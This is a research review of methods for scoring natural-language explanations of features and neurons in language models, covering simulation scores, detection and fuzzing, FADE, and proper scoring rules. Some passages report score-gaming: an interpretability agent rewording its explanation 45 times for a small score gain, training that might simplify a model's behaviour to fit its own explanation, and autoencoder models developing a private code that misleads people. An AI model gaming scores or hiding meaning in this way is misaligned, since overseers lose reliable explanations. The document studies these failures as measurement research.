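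Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the random draw and reporting the ICC before interpreting any scores. Averaging several draws would also help, but if a single draw has an ICC of 0.12 once the common shift is removed, reaching 0.75 would take about 22 draws per feature.

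## Choosing and training explanations to raise the score

Besides reporting scores, researchers write many explanations of a feature and keep the one that scores highest, or train an explainer on the top-scoring ones. Faults in the score can then shape the explanations.

### Changing the explanation or the feature

OpenAI tried two ways of raising scores in 2023. One was to revise the explanation. GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples, the researchers recorded the neuron's activations on them, and GPT-4 rewrote the explanation to fit those activations. Bills and colleagues report that this raised scores. This is a sensible way to look for false claims because the new texts test the explanation directly. But a top-and-random score can stay the same when an explanation improves. In the earlier "stop" neuron example, the overly broad explanation and the correct one both scored 1. Ma and colleagues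 later divided explanations into separate components and refined them through a branching search, and report that both changes improved quality.

The other way to raise the score was to change the feature. A direction gives a weight to each number in a layer's internal state, and its activation on token t is v·hₜ, where v is the list of weights and hₜ is the internal state. Atkinson and Feucht describe how OpenAI started from a random direction, explained it and simulated its activations as usual. With the simulated values held fixed, the correlation is a differentiable function of v, so OpenAI could use its gradient to adjust each weight to raise the score. Repeating this cycle produced the layer 10 directions mentioned earlier, which had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for ordinary neurons.

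To see where such a gain can come from, suppose the explanation is "names of months" and the simulator predicts activation only on "March".

| | Rain | fell | in | March | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.58 |
| Neuron 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Neuron 1 minus neuron 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The explanation is the same in every row, and the score rises because the feature has changed to fit it. "Names of months" explains the new direction well, but it explains neuron 1 no better than before. The high score shows that the layer contains a direction matching the phrase. This is a modest finding, since Huang and colleagues could match many concepts with small groups of randomly chosen neurons.

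The adjustment can also copy the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator wrongly predicts activation on "may" in "it may rain", a direction that is active there will score higher than one that isn't. A direction with many adjustable weights can even fit noise. If the simulated values were random, the best choice of d weights on n independent tokens would still give an average r² of d/(n − 1), or 0.1 for 100 weights and 1,001 tokens. This overfitting would show up only when the direction is scored on new text.

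A similar problem could arise when a model explains its own behavior. *Self-CTRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward a model according to how well a simulator can predict its behavior from the model's own explanation. The paper's example of an easily simulated explanation is that the model refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb", which the paper notes would be a poor policy. If training can change the behavior as well as the explanation, it could raise the score by making the behavior simpler.

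### Keeping the best of 25 descriptions

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, built the score into a pipeline that described all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They work at Transluce, an interpretability research group. These neurons can have negative activations, so each neuron got one description for its most positive activations and another for its most negative. The pipeline worked as follows:

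1. The researchers divided a large collection of chats and web pages into training, validation and test texts.
2. GPT-4o mini saw 10 to 20 of the neuron's strongest training excerpts, with the most active tokens marked, and wrote a description. It did this many times with varied prompts.
3. The researchers computed each description's simulation score on 25 validation excerpts, 20 of them the strongest and five random.
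4. The researchers kept the highest-scoring description.
5. They trained GPT-4o mini on the best of 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, then used the trained version to write 25 candidates for every neuron in the model.

The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, later trained on winning descriptions of 8,000 neurons, scored slightly higher than the trained GPT-4o mini.

Selection can make a large difference. For one neuron, five candidate explanations scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The worst said the neuron responded to terms related to technical information, while the best listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". The gains shrank as the number of candidates grew, following a power law. The original GPT-4o mini would have needed about 150 candidates to match the best of 50 from a version trained on the highest-scoring explanations. Asking the explainer to reason step by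 step lowered the scores, and Choi and colleagues suspect it made the candidates less varied.

They also compared the pipeline with an expert, one of the paper's authors, on 100 neurons. The expert made about three attempts per neuron and could check each description's validation score and revise it. On the test texts, the automated descriptions averaged 0.61 and the expert's averaged 0.55, with the automated description scoring higher for 75 neurons. This is good evidence that the pipeline can match a careful person at raising the score, although it had 25 attempts per neuron. The comparison doesn't show which descriptions other readers would find more accurate.

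The sample has 20 top excerpts and only five random ones, so it is even more lopsided than OpenAI's. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions may not represent weaker activations. After using the descriptions early on, they also became convinced that they needed a score based on precision, because steering a model requires knowing which similar contexts do not activate a neuron.

### Why the winning score is too high

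The highest of several noisy scores is usually an overestimate, because the winner tends to be lucky as well as good. Call an explanation's average score over many samples its true score. Suppose the candidates' true scores average 0.5 with a standard deviation of τ, and each measured score includes independent noise with a standard deviation of σ. If both follow a normal distribution, the winner of k candidates has these expected scores:

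Measured score = 0.5 + mₖ√(τ² + σ²)

True score = 0.5 + mₖτ² / √(τ² + σ²)

Here mₖ is the expected maximum of k standard normal draws, about 1.16 for k = 5 and 1.97 for k = 25. The next table uses σ = 0.1 and compares equally good candidates (τ = 0) with candidates of varying quality (τ = 0.1).

| Candidates | Equally good: measured | Equally good: true | Varying quality: measured | Varying quality: true |
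|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 25 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

When the candidates are equally good, the whole gain is due to chance. When they vary in quality, selection finds better explanations, but half of the apparent gain in this example is still due to chance. Only noise that differs between candidates matters, because a sample that is easy for every candidate raises all their scores without affecting which one is selected.

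Scoring the winning description again on new texts removes this error. Choi and colleagues did this for 100 neurons, and the best of 25 descriptions scored only 0.04 lower on average. If the true scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, a drop of that size would correspond to noise of about 0.05, and selection would still have raised the true score by about 0.18. Luck therefore inflated their scores only slightly, but it could inflate them much more if scores were as unstable as in Van der Ben and colleagues' repeated runs.

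### Habits of the simulator

Scoring explanations on new texts does not correct an error that the simulator makes on every text. Suppose that some candidates also score higher because their wording happens to suit one simulator, and that this effect also has a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of 25 candidates would then score 0.84 on the texts used for selection and 0.73 on new texts, but only 0.61 with a second simulator that does not make the same errors.

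The risk is greater if researchers train the simulator. Choi and colleagues trained theirs to predict real activations from automated descriptions, first from randomly chosen candidates and then from the winning candidates. Many such descriptions are imperfect, so the simulator could learn to fill in what they leave out. For example, it might learn that a neuron described by a single word usually activates on that word only in certain phrases. Its predictions would then improve, which would raise the score of an incomplete description.

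To check, they rescored the expert comparison with a larger Llama model that had no such training. The automated descriptions still scored higher, 0.38 to 0.34, and did better on 65 of the 100 neurons. The simulator's training therefore doesn't fully explain their advantage, although the two Llama models may share some tendencies.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the explainer receives a feature's direction instead of example texts. It learned from Neuronpedia's explanations of SAE features and then explained features it had not seen. Its explanations had an average simulation score of 0.456, slightly above the 0.433 for Neuronpedia's own explanations of the same features. Learning from many examples may have averaged out the errors in individual explanations. But the simulator had also learned from Neuronpedia's explanations,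 so the explainer may instead have picked up the phrasing that the simulator handled best, and we can't tell from the score which of these happened.

The evidence of shortcuts is clearer in a related task, where a simulator reads an explanation of a text classifier and predicts the classifier's answers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found that simulators often ignored the explanation and classified the text themselves. Hiding the class names was meant to prevent this, but an "explanation" that only revealed the hidden names then beat the other methods of its type, even though it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

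### Training an explainer on activations

The explainer in *SAEExplainer* also receives a feature's direction and first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's explanations. It then writes six candidate explanations for each feature, and another model writes four texts from each candidate. A candidate's reward is the feature's highest activation on any token of its four texts. Direct preference optimization then makes the explainer more likely to write the candidate with the highest reward and less likely to write one with a lower reward. The researchers did this twice, using new candidates from the improved explainer the second time.

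Testing new texts can expose an explanation that never triggers the feature. But a reward based on the single highest activation gives no credit for completeness. For the earlier feature, which has an activation of 10 on French words and 2 on Spanish words, the explanation "French words" earns 10. If each of the four texts for "French and Spanish words" uses one of the two languages at random, all four will be Spanish one time in 16, so the complete explanation earns slightly less, 9.5 on average.

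The trained explainer did well on a similar test with ten new texts per feature. A text succeeded if it activated the feature at more than half of the feature's highest recorded value, so this test also leaves out weak activations. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, 46% of texts succeeded for the trained explainer, compared with 21% for Neuronpedia's default explanations and 40% for explanations by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

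Training made the explanations more specific. One began as seven words about naval ships and their specifications, and none of its texts succeeded. After two rounds it had 17 words, covering shipbuilding, the Royal Navy and canceled ships, and all of its texts succeeded. Another grew from five words about HTML tags to 14 about the tags for superscript. These examples were chosen to show improvement, so they don't show how much length changed on average. In a broader comparison of 2,000 features, the rate at which very different features had unusually similar explanations fell from 15.9% with Neuronpedia's explanations to 3.7% with the trained ones, so training may also reduce the problem of shared labels.

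When the researchers increased the number of candidates from two to ten, more of the new texts activated the feature, but the explanations became worse at identifying the feature's effect on the model's output. The researchers suggest that selecting for high activation narrows an explanation's meaning. One text written for the feature about the programming language Dart reached an activation of 135.5, while the highest value Neuronpedia had stored was 80.6. The researchers treat this as confirmation of the explanation. But a sentence packed with Dart terms is unusual, so the result may also mean that the explanation is more useful for producing extreme activations than for describing ordinary ones.

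People could still use the explanations. Three annotators read an explanation and chose which of two similar texts activated the feature. They averaged 43.7 correct answers out of 50 with the trained explainer's explanations, 40.7 with Claude's and 31.0 with Neuronpedia's default ones. Guessing would average 25. The activating texts all had high activations, so the test is strong evidence of readability but provides little evidence about completeness.

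### Wording that only a model can use

Training can also produce text that works for another model but misleads a person. The best evidence comes from natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). One language model, the verbalizer, describes another model's whole internal state on a token, rather than a single feature. A second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild that state from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for accurate reconstructions. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trained a version on Qwen3-8B with 500 steps of reinforcement learning.

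The reward resembles a simulation score because a model has to recover numbers from a description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the reward also discards scale, since the method normalizes both internal states before comparing them. Unlike OpenAI's simulator, however, the reconstructor learns alongside the verbalizer, so the two can start using words in a way nobody else would. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that a penalty discourages this by keeping the verbalizer's word choices close to those it made before reinforcement learning, though a description that keeps its original style can still be false.

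Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that the descriptions became more informative as reconstruction improved. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, however, rewarding reconstruction did not keep the descriptions plausible. When the verbalizer started with plausible descriptions, their measured plausibility fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. When it started with implausible ones, which might say that a baking recipe is about dogs, plausibility rose only from 0.08% to 0.7%. These results may not hold for larger models.

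*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested individual claims by reversing them and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. In some cases the reconstruction depended on the wording of a false claim, because the reconstructor was using the words as a signal regardless of what they meant to a person. This is the private code that OpenAI's researchers worried about in 2023. Testing on new texts would not expose it, because the two models would keep using the same code.

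### Experts who scored below automated labels

An agent can investigate a feature before explaining it. *SAGE* (2025), for example, tests several explanations of a feature and refines them over many rounds. Parkhamchuk and Payne built such an agent for the fall 2025 round of the SPAR research program and compared it with human experts.

They began with 50 explanations from EleutherAI's delphi software and judged 19 of them inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven missed that the feature was mainly about the model's next word, two were false and three were unclear or too long. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could write its own test sentences, examine weak activations, amplify the feature and check its scores. The experts used Neuronpedia, where they could also test sentences and amplify features. The next table gives average scores for 27 features of Gemma 2 2B. The embedding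 score compares numerical representations of the explanation and the texts.

| Explanations | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |

The straightforward reading is that the experts wrote worse explanations, perhaps because they misjudged some features or gave too much space to rare triggers. Parkhamchuk and Payne, using their own criteria, consider the experts' explanations better. Those criteria include covering edge cases and stating effects on the output. But Parkhamchuk and Payne did not report a blind comparison by other readers.

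Alternatively, the scores may have missed what the experts valued. One feature strongly supports this. Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", had a detection score of 97.5%. The expert's explanation covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. If the judge had applied both explanations correctly, its answers would have differed only on texts containing "thus far" or "to date". That could explain the gap only if more than a third of the test texts contained one of those phrases without activating the feature, which is very unlikely. The judge must have misapplied the longer explanation, perhaps by answering "yes" to texts that merely contained "so" or "to".

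For another feature, the expert wrote that it predicts a next word related to applications. This explanation scored 55% on detection, against 85.5% for Delphi's description of the input. Detection does not directly reward a correct account of the feature's effect on the output. The nearly equal embedding scores also suggest that the experts identified the right subject, although those scores may not reflect the details they added.

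The agent sometimes pursued a higher score at the expense of investigating the feature. For one feature, it tested four theories, then made 45 attempts at rewording its explanation to gain about two percentage points, without investigating any further. It rarely used the tool for amplifying features, because the findings didn't improve its score. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised its instructions, its explanations became more like Delphi's. A simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the highest-scoring one scored higher than both the agent and Delphi.

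Transluce's expert, who revised each description to raise its simulation score, came much closer to the automated descriptions (0.55 against 0.61) than the experts in the later study, who wrote for a reader. The two studies used different scores, so comparing them can't show how much of the later experts' deficit came from writing for a reader. A better test would give both kinds of explanation to people who don't know the source, and ask them to predict weak activations as well as strong ones.

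## Other scores for explanations, including proper scoring rules

Detection and fuzzing are two of five scores that EleutherAI developed as cheaper alternatives to simulation. Later researchers added scores that test for particular faults. None of these scores uses a forecast of how likely each activation level is. Such a forecast can be scored with proper scoring rules, which come from weather forecasting, and OpenAI's simulator already produces the probabilities they require.

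### Five alternatives to simulation

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes all five scores. Four measure how well an explanation helps a model separate texts that activate a feature from texts that don't.

In detection, the judge reads the explanation and five shuffled texts and answers 1 or 0 for each. The score is the share of correct answers. The judge doesn't have to say which token activates the feature, so an explanation can score well by naming the right kind of text. Fuzzing has the same format, but the judge decides whether every marked token fits the explanation. (The marks can also give away the answer, as Chen found.)

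Surprisal scoring uses a base model, which is a model trained only to predict text. The model reads each text x once after the explanation z and once after a dummy explanation z₀, "Various unrelated sentences". The explanation's value for that text is

log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

A good explanation should make activating texts easier to predict. The score is the chance that a random activating text has a higher value than a random non-activating one, so guessing gives 0.5. Embedding scoring computes the same chance but takes the value to be the similarity between the explanation and the text, after a small model with 400 million parameters turns both into vectors. A model with 7 billion parameters did not give much higher scores.

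Intervention scoring is about the feature's effect on the output. The researchers amplify the feature while the model continues 30 prompts by up to eight tokens, and they also collect continuations without the change. A scorer model then reads each passage and computes how probable the explanation is as a description of what the passage contains. The score is

S = E[log p(z | amplified text)] − E[log p(z | normal text)]

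If the amplification is strong enough, the model produces nearly the same words after every prompt. This output is easy to describe but provides little information about the feature. The paper therefore compares features only at equal strength, measured by how far the amplification shifts the model's next-token probabilities.

The next table gives the cost of scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B on 100 texts each. Its rank correlations measure agreement with simulation over 800 explanations and with people over 81.

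| Score | Cost | Agreement with simulation | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | about $50 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | not reported | 0.15 | 0.34 |

The $3,600 is for OpenAI's faster method, which needs the probabilities the simulator assigns to tokens in its own prompt. Providers of the leading closed models don't reveal these, and simulating one token at a time costs about $18,700. The paper gives no price for intervention scoring and doesn't compare it with simulation. It reports a slight negative correlation between intervention and fuzzing scores, so some features that are hard to describe by their inputs are easier to describe by their effects.

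Fuzzing agrees best with simulation because both depend on finding the active tokens. It is a good substitute that takes less compute, but it is likely to share simulation's faults. The human ratings are weak evidence about overly broad explanations, since raters chose among four statements about how well an explanation fits a given text. For example, the overly broad explanation "the word 'stop'" fits every text in which the "stop" neuron is active.

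Disagreements between the scores can be more informative than any single score. An explanation about web addresses that contain query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing judge only had to tell marked addresses from other marked text, while the simulator had to predict which part of an address activates the feature, and the explanation doesn't specify that part. Another explanation, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. It describes tokens such as "is" well enough but barely helps identify which sentences activate the feature.

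These scores remain in use. *DECODE* (2026), a system for diagnosing failed explanations, computes three of them for each of three explanations of a feature and measures how much the explanations agree.

### Counterexamples from similar features

Random texts rarely expose an overly broad explanation, so in 2024 EleutherAI tried using texts that activate neighboring features as counterexamples. Neighboring features have similar decoder directions, which are the vectors they contribute when the SAE rebuilds the model's internal state. These features often respond to related inputs, which makes the counterexamples harder.

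The earlier infection and cancer features share the explanation "diseases". If the counterexamples are random texts that never mention disease, a careful judge using this explanation gets a detection score (balanced accuracy) of 1 for the infection feature. If half of the counterexamples come from the cancer feature, the judge wrongly accepts them and the score falls to 0.75. If all of them do, the score falls to 0.5, which is no better than guessing, while the explanation "infections" scores 1 in all three cases.

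EleutherAI left its results in an appendix because its method didn't fully account for features that are active together. If a text activates both features, a judge is right to accept it, so it isn't a counterexample. Discarding such texts would fix this. The method also finds only the confusions that other features happen to represent, which is harder to fix. "Bus stop" would test the "stop" neuron's explanation only if some similar feature responds to that phrase.

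### Separate measures for separate faults

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports four scores because a single number can't show whether an explanation is too broad, too narrow or irrelevant to the model's output.

Clarity measures whether texts that a language model writes from the explanation activate the feature. The researchers compare the feature's activations on these texts with its activations on random natural texts. Clarity is |2 × AUC − 1|, where AUC is the chance that a written text activates the feature more strongly than a random one.

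Responsiveness uses only natural texts, drawn from different levels of activation. A language model rates whether each text expresses the explanation's concept clearly, partially or not at all. The researchers drop the partial cases and compute the same formula for the other two groups. Purity uses the same ratings but gives more weight to the strongest activations. It is the average precision,

AP = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) × pⱼ

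where pⱼ is the share of texts above activation threshold j that express the concept, and rⱼ is the share of the concept's texts that lie above the threshold. Puri and colleagues treat the feature as a detector of the concept, so the usual terms switch places. Their pⱼ is the explanation's recall among strong activations, and their rⱼ is its precision.

Suppose a feature activates at 10 on ten texts about cats, at 5 on ten texts about dogs, and not at all on 80 others, and its explanation is "dogs". Clarity is close to 1, because texts written about dogs activate the feature and random texts almost never do. Responsiveness is 0.78, because the dog texts activate the feature more strongly than 80 of the 90 other texts and less strongly than the remaining ten. Purity is 0.5, because half of the texts with an activation of at least 5 are about cats. The gap between clarity and purity shows that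 the explanation is incomplete.

An overly broad explanation can produce the opposite pattern. One of the paper's features responds to the idiom "under one's belt", but its explanation was "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high, but clarity was low because a model asked to write about belts doesn't normally use the idiom. *Semantic Regexes* likewise notes that clarity favors slightly narrow explanations, while detection and fuzzing favor slightly broad ones, so it makes sense to report all three.

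The fourth measure, faithfulness, is about the feature's effect on the model's output. The researchers multiply the feature's activation by several factors, let the model continue random texts, and have a language model judge what share of the continuations express the concept. If R is the highest share across these factors and R₀ is the share with the feature set to zero, faithfulness is (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀), or zero if R is below R₀. Faithfulness can't detect a feature that suppresses a concept.

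Puri and colleagues also tested the neuron descriptions that Choi and colleagues had selected and trained for high simulation scores. The top 10% by simulation score had only slightly higher clarity and responsiveness than a random sample, and lower purity. This is direct evidence that a description can get a high simulation score while missing some of the inputs that activate the neuron. Puri and colleagues' own descriptions had somewhat lower clarity but much higher responsiveness and purity.

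The ratings are less reliable for borderline texts. GPT-4o mini, the usual rater, agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as not expressing the concept, but on only 45% of those it rated as partial. Dropping the partial cases removes much of this noise, but also removes the texts most likely to expose a vague explanation.

### Scoring a feature without an explanation

An explanation may score low because the feature has no clear pattern or because the explanation is poor. The odd-one-out test in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, ICLR 2026) helps to tell these cases apart because it uses no explanation. A judge instead tries to find the text that doesn't belong. Across 56 features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on this test had a rank correlation of 0.85 with people's accuracy. If a judge can reliably find the text that doesn't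 belong but the explanation of the same feature scores badly, the feature has a pattern that the explainer or the scorer has missed.

The language model's accuracy correlated at 0.74 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores. A version of the test that needs less compute uses an embedding model with 22 million parameters to check whether activating texts lie close together. It performed close to chance except on the strongest activations, and it correlated at only 0.48 with people's accuracy.

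The next table compares what the scores test. It omits odd-one-out because that score involves no explanation, but the odd-one-out variant with texts from different deciles shows whether a feature's meaning changes with activation strength.

| Score | Overly broad claims | Missed triggers | Activation strength | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, top-and-random | weakly | strong ones | relative only | no |
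| Detection, fuzzing | with similar counterexamples | yes | no | no |
| Surprisal, embedding | weakly | yes, but imprecisely | no | no |
| Intervention | no | no | no | yes |
| Clarity | yes | no | order only | no |
| Responsiveness | weakly | partly | order only | no |
| Purity | weakly | strong ones | order only | no |
| Faithfulness | no | no | no | yes |

The activation-strength column has the largest gap. No score in the table measures whether a simulator predicts 2 for a token whose activation is 2.

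### A probability for every activation level

To use a proper scoring rule, researchers would keep the probabilities that the simulator assigns to the levels 0 to 10 instead of averaging them. The logarithmic penalty for a token is −ln p(y), where p(y) is the probability of the level y that occurs. The ranked probability score also takes account of how far off the forecast was:

RPS = Σ (F(k) − 1{y ≤ k})², for k = 0 to 9

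F(k) is the forecast probability of a level no higher than k, and 1{y ≤ k} is 1 if the real level is no higher than k and 0 otherwise. Each term is a Brier score for a yes-or-no question. The rainfall model in *Skillful Twelve Hour Precipitation Forecasts using Large Context Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same construction with 512 levels.

The word in the earlier example activates a feature at 10 on three uses out of ten and at 0 on the rest. A cautious forecast gives a 30% chance to 10 and a 70% chance to 0. If the activation turns out to be 10, the logarithmic penalty is −ln 0.3, or 1.20. For the ranked score, the forecast gave a 70% chance that the activation would be no higher than k, for each k from 0 to 9. The activation was higher every time, so the penalty is 10 × 0.7² = 4.9.

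The table compares this with two confident forecasts. One gives 95% to level 10 and 5% to level 0. The other gives 90% to level 3, 7% to level 0 and 3% to level 10. Lower penalties are better. The averages are calculated assuming that the activation is 10 on 30% of uses.

| Forecast | Log, if 10 | Log, if 0 | Log, average | RPS, if 10 | RPS, if 0 | RPS, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.20 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 4.90 | 0.90 | 2.10 |
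| Confident in 10 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 2.11 | 0.03 | 9.03 | 6.33 |
| Confident in 3 | 3.51 | 2.66 | 2.91 | 6.60 | 2.60 | 3.80 |

The forecast that is confident in 10 scores well when the activation is 10, but the cautious forecast has the best average under both proper scores. Simulation scoring gives the same result for the cautious forecast and the one that is confident in 3, because both average exactly 3. The two proper scores rank the confident forecasts in opposite order because the logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to what happened, while the ranked score is better for a forecast near the outcome, as 3 is to 0.

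Scoring whole distributions can also change which explanation ranks first. The earlier feature activates at 10 on ten French words and at 2 on forty Spanish words in a text of 1,000 tokens, and correlation ranked "French words" above the complete "French and Spanish words". Suppose the simulator predicts the true frequency of each activation value within each group of tokens that the explanation distinguishes. Given "French and Spanish words", it assigns each such word an 80% chance of activating at 2 and a 20% chance of activating at 10. The penalties below are totals for the whole text.

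| Explanation | Correlation | Squared error | Log penalty | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French words | 0.93 | 154 | 168 | 77 |
| French and Spanish words | 0.74 | 512 | 25 | 64 |
| French words, and Spanish a fifth as strongly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both new scores rank the complete explanation above "French words". The margin is wide for the logarithmic score, because a simulator told only about French assigns a 4% probability to each Spanish word's real activation. Not every proper score gives this ranking, since squared error is proper for predicted means but still ranks "French words" higher. All three proper scores rank the explanation with strengths first, because it contains all the information in the others.

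The result also depends on the simulator being cautious. If it took "French and Spanish words" to mean that an activation of 10 was certain, it would have an RPS of 320 and an infinite logarithmic penalty. Researchers would need to set a minimum probability for every level. They would also need finer levels near zero, because an activation below a twentieth of the maximum rounds to 0 on this scale, so a weak trigger could be lost before scoring.

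### Strong activations and the forecaster's dilemma

Researchers who care most about strong activations may want them to count for more, just as weather forecasters want storms and heat waves to count for more. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) uses a threshold-weighted score for heavy rain, which adds up the Brier scores only for thresholds above a chosen value. With eleven activation levels, the RPS sum would start at a higher k. The score still penalizes false alarms because it covers every token, including those where the feature is inactive.

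For the word that is active on three uses out of ten, keeping only k = 7, 8 and 9 gives the cautious forecast an average penalty of 0.63 and the forecast that is confident in 10 a penalty of 1.90, so the score still favors honesty. But *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) points out that such scores are proper but not strictly proper, because they ignore how a forecast behaves below the threshold. It recommends combining them with an unweighted score.

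In the French and Spanish example, the whole RPS penalty of 77 for "French words" comes from k = 0 and 1, while the whole penalty of 64 for the complete explanation comes from k = 2 to 9. A score that starts at k = 2 or higher would therefore give "French words" a perfect result. A researcher looking for missed weak triggers could instead give more weight to the lowest levels, which would favor the complete explanation.

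*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that the simpler approach of scoring forecasts only when something extreme has happened rewards exaggeration. If people judge forecasters only after disasters, the best strategy is always to predict disaster. In the paper's simulation, one forecaster knew the true expected value of every outcome, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to it each time. Over all 10,000 outcomes, the first forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an error of 1.61 compared with 2.12.

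Top excerpts create the same problem, because researchers choose them for their high activations. If a sample contained only uses of the word with an activation of 10, the logarithmic penalty would be 0.05 for the forecast that is confident in 10 and 1.20 for the honest one. Random excerpts help only if they contain the word too. In this example, the confident forecast gets the lower average penalty once top excerpts supply more than about 57% of the word's uses in the sample, and for a rare word they may supply all of them. *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds* (2024) warns more generally that giving certain outcomes extra weight encourages forecasters to depart from what they believe.

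This choice can reverse a comparison. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared three AI weather models with a physics-based model on record heat, cold and wind. The physics-based model tended to win when the comparison included only records that occurred, but the AI models generally won under threshold-weighted scores. The AI models predicted too few records and lost points mostly for misses. The physics-based model predicted more records and lost points mostly for false alarms, which the first comparison ignores.

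Threshold weighting has its own bias when the forecast is a single number. The version of squared error that Biegert and colleagues used penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size on the other side of the threshold. They suggest that this may encourage less extreme predictions.

Lerch and colleagues also point out that it is safer to select cases by the forecast than by the outcome. For feature explanations, this would mean collecting texts where the simulator predicts a strong activation, whatever the feature's actual activation. Such a sample would include "bus stop" for the explanation "the word 'stop'". The sample would contain few triggers that the explanation misses, so it could only supplement texts chosen in other ways.

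### What a proper score would leave untested

A proper score rewards the simulator for reporting the probabilities it actually assigns, but it doesn't reward the explainer for honest wording. Suppose an explainer could write either that a word always activates a feature or that it sometimes does. A simulator trained on many exaggerated explanations might learn to forecast a 30% chance of activation in both cases. The two explanations would then get the same score, but the first would still mislead a person who read it.

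The sample also still determines which claims get tested. For example, the explanation "the word 'stop'" can receive no penalty if every "stop" in the sample follows "don't" or "won't".

An average score over all tokens can also look excellent when the explanation is useless. Suppose an on-or-off feature is active on one token in 1,000. A simulator that gets no information from the explanation can still predict a 0.1% chance of activation on every token. Its average logarithmic penalty is then 0.008 over all tokens, but 6.9 over the active tokens alone.

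Neuroscientists who predict the activity of real neurons deal with this by measuring the gain over a constant forecast. In *Neural Latents Benchmark '21* (2021), models predict how often a neuron fires at each moment, and the score is

bits per spike = (L_model − L_constant) / (n × ln 2)

L is the log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithmic scores, and n is the number of times the neuron fired. The constant forecast uses the neuron's average firing rate. If the same formula counted active tokens instead of spikes, the useless explanation would get 0 bits per active token and a perfect one would get about 11.4.

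### Probabilities that researchers average away

No published study appears to have graded feature explanations by applying a logarithmic or ranked probability score to predictions of the activations. Surprisal scoring starts from logarithmic scores, but these measure predictions of the text rather than the activations, and the final score depends only on their order.

The probabilities needed for a proper scoring rule are often available. The Llama simulator in Chen's study assigns a probability to each level from 0 to 10, but Chen keeps only the probability-weighted average of the levels. Choi and colleagues came closer to proper scoring when they trained a simulator to predict the correct level for each token, since the usual loss for such training is the logarithmic score. But they used the training loss to improve the simulator, and then chose among descriptions by correlation.

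Some evidence suggests that an untrained simulator can be poorly calibrated. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, replaced the real activations inside Pythia-160M with simulated ones, using a transcoder with 32,768 features, of which 32 are active on each token. The simulator, Llama 3 8B, predicted high activations several orders of magnitude too often. It correctly rejected only about 80% of inactive features, which would mean about 6,500 false alarms per token.

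They corrected the predictions by matching the distribution of each feature's simulated values to the distribution of its real values. Even then, the rewritten model predicted text about as badly as it did with the component's output set to zero. The correction removed many false alarms but also silenced some features that the simulator had rightly predicted to be active. Explanations with higher detection scores led to fewer errors of both kinds, so detection scores carry useful information about an explanation, although they don't measure activation strength.
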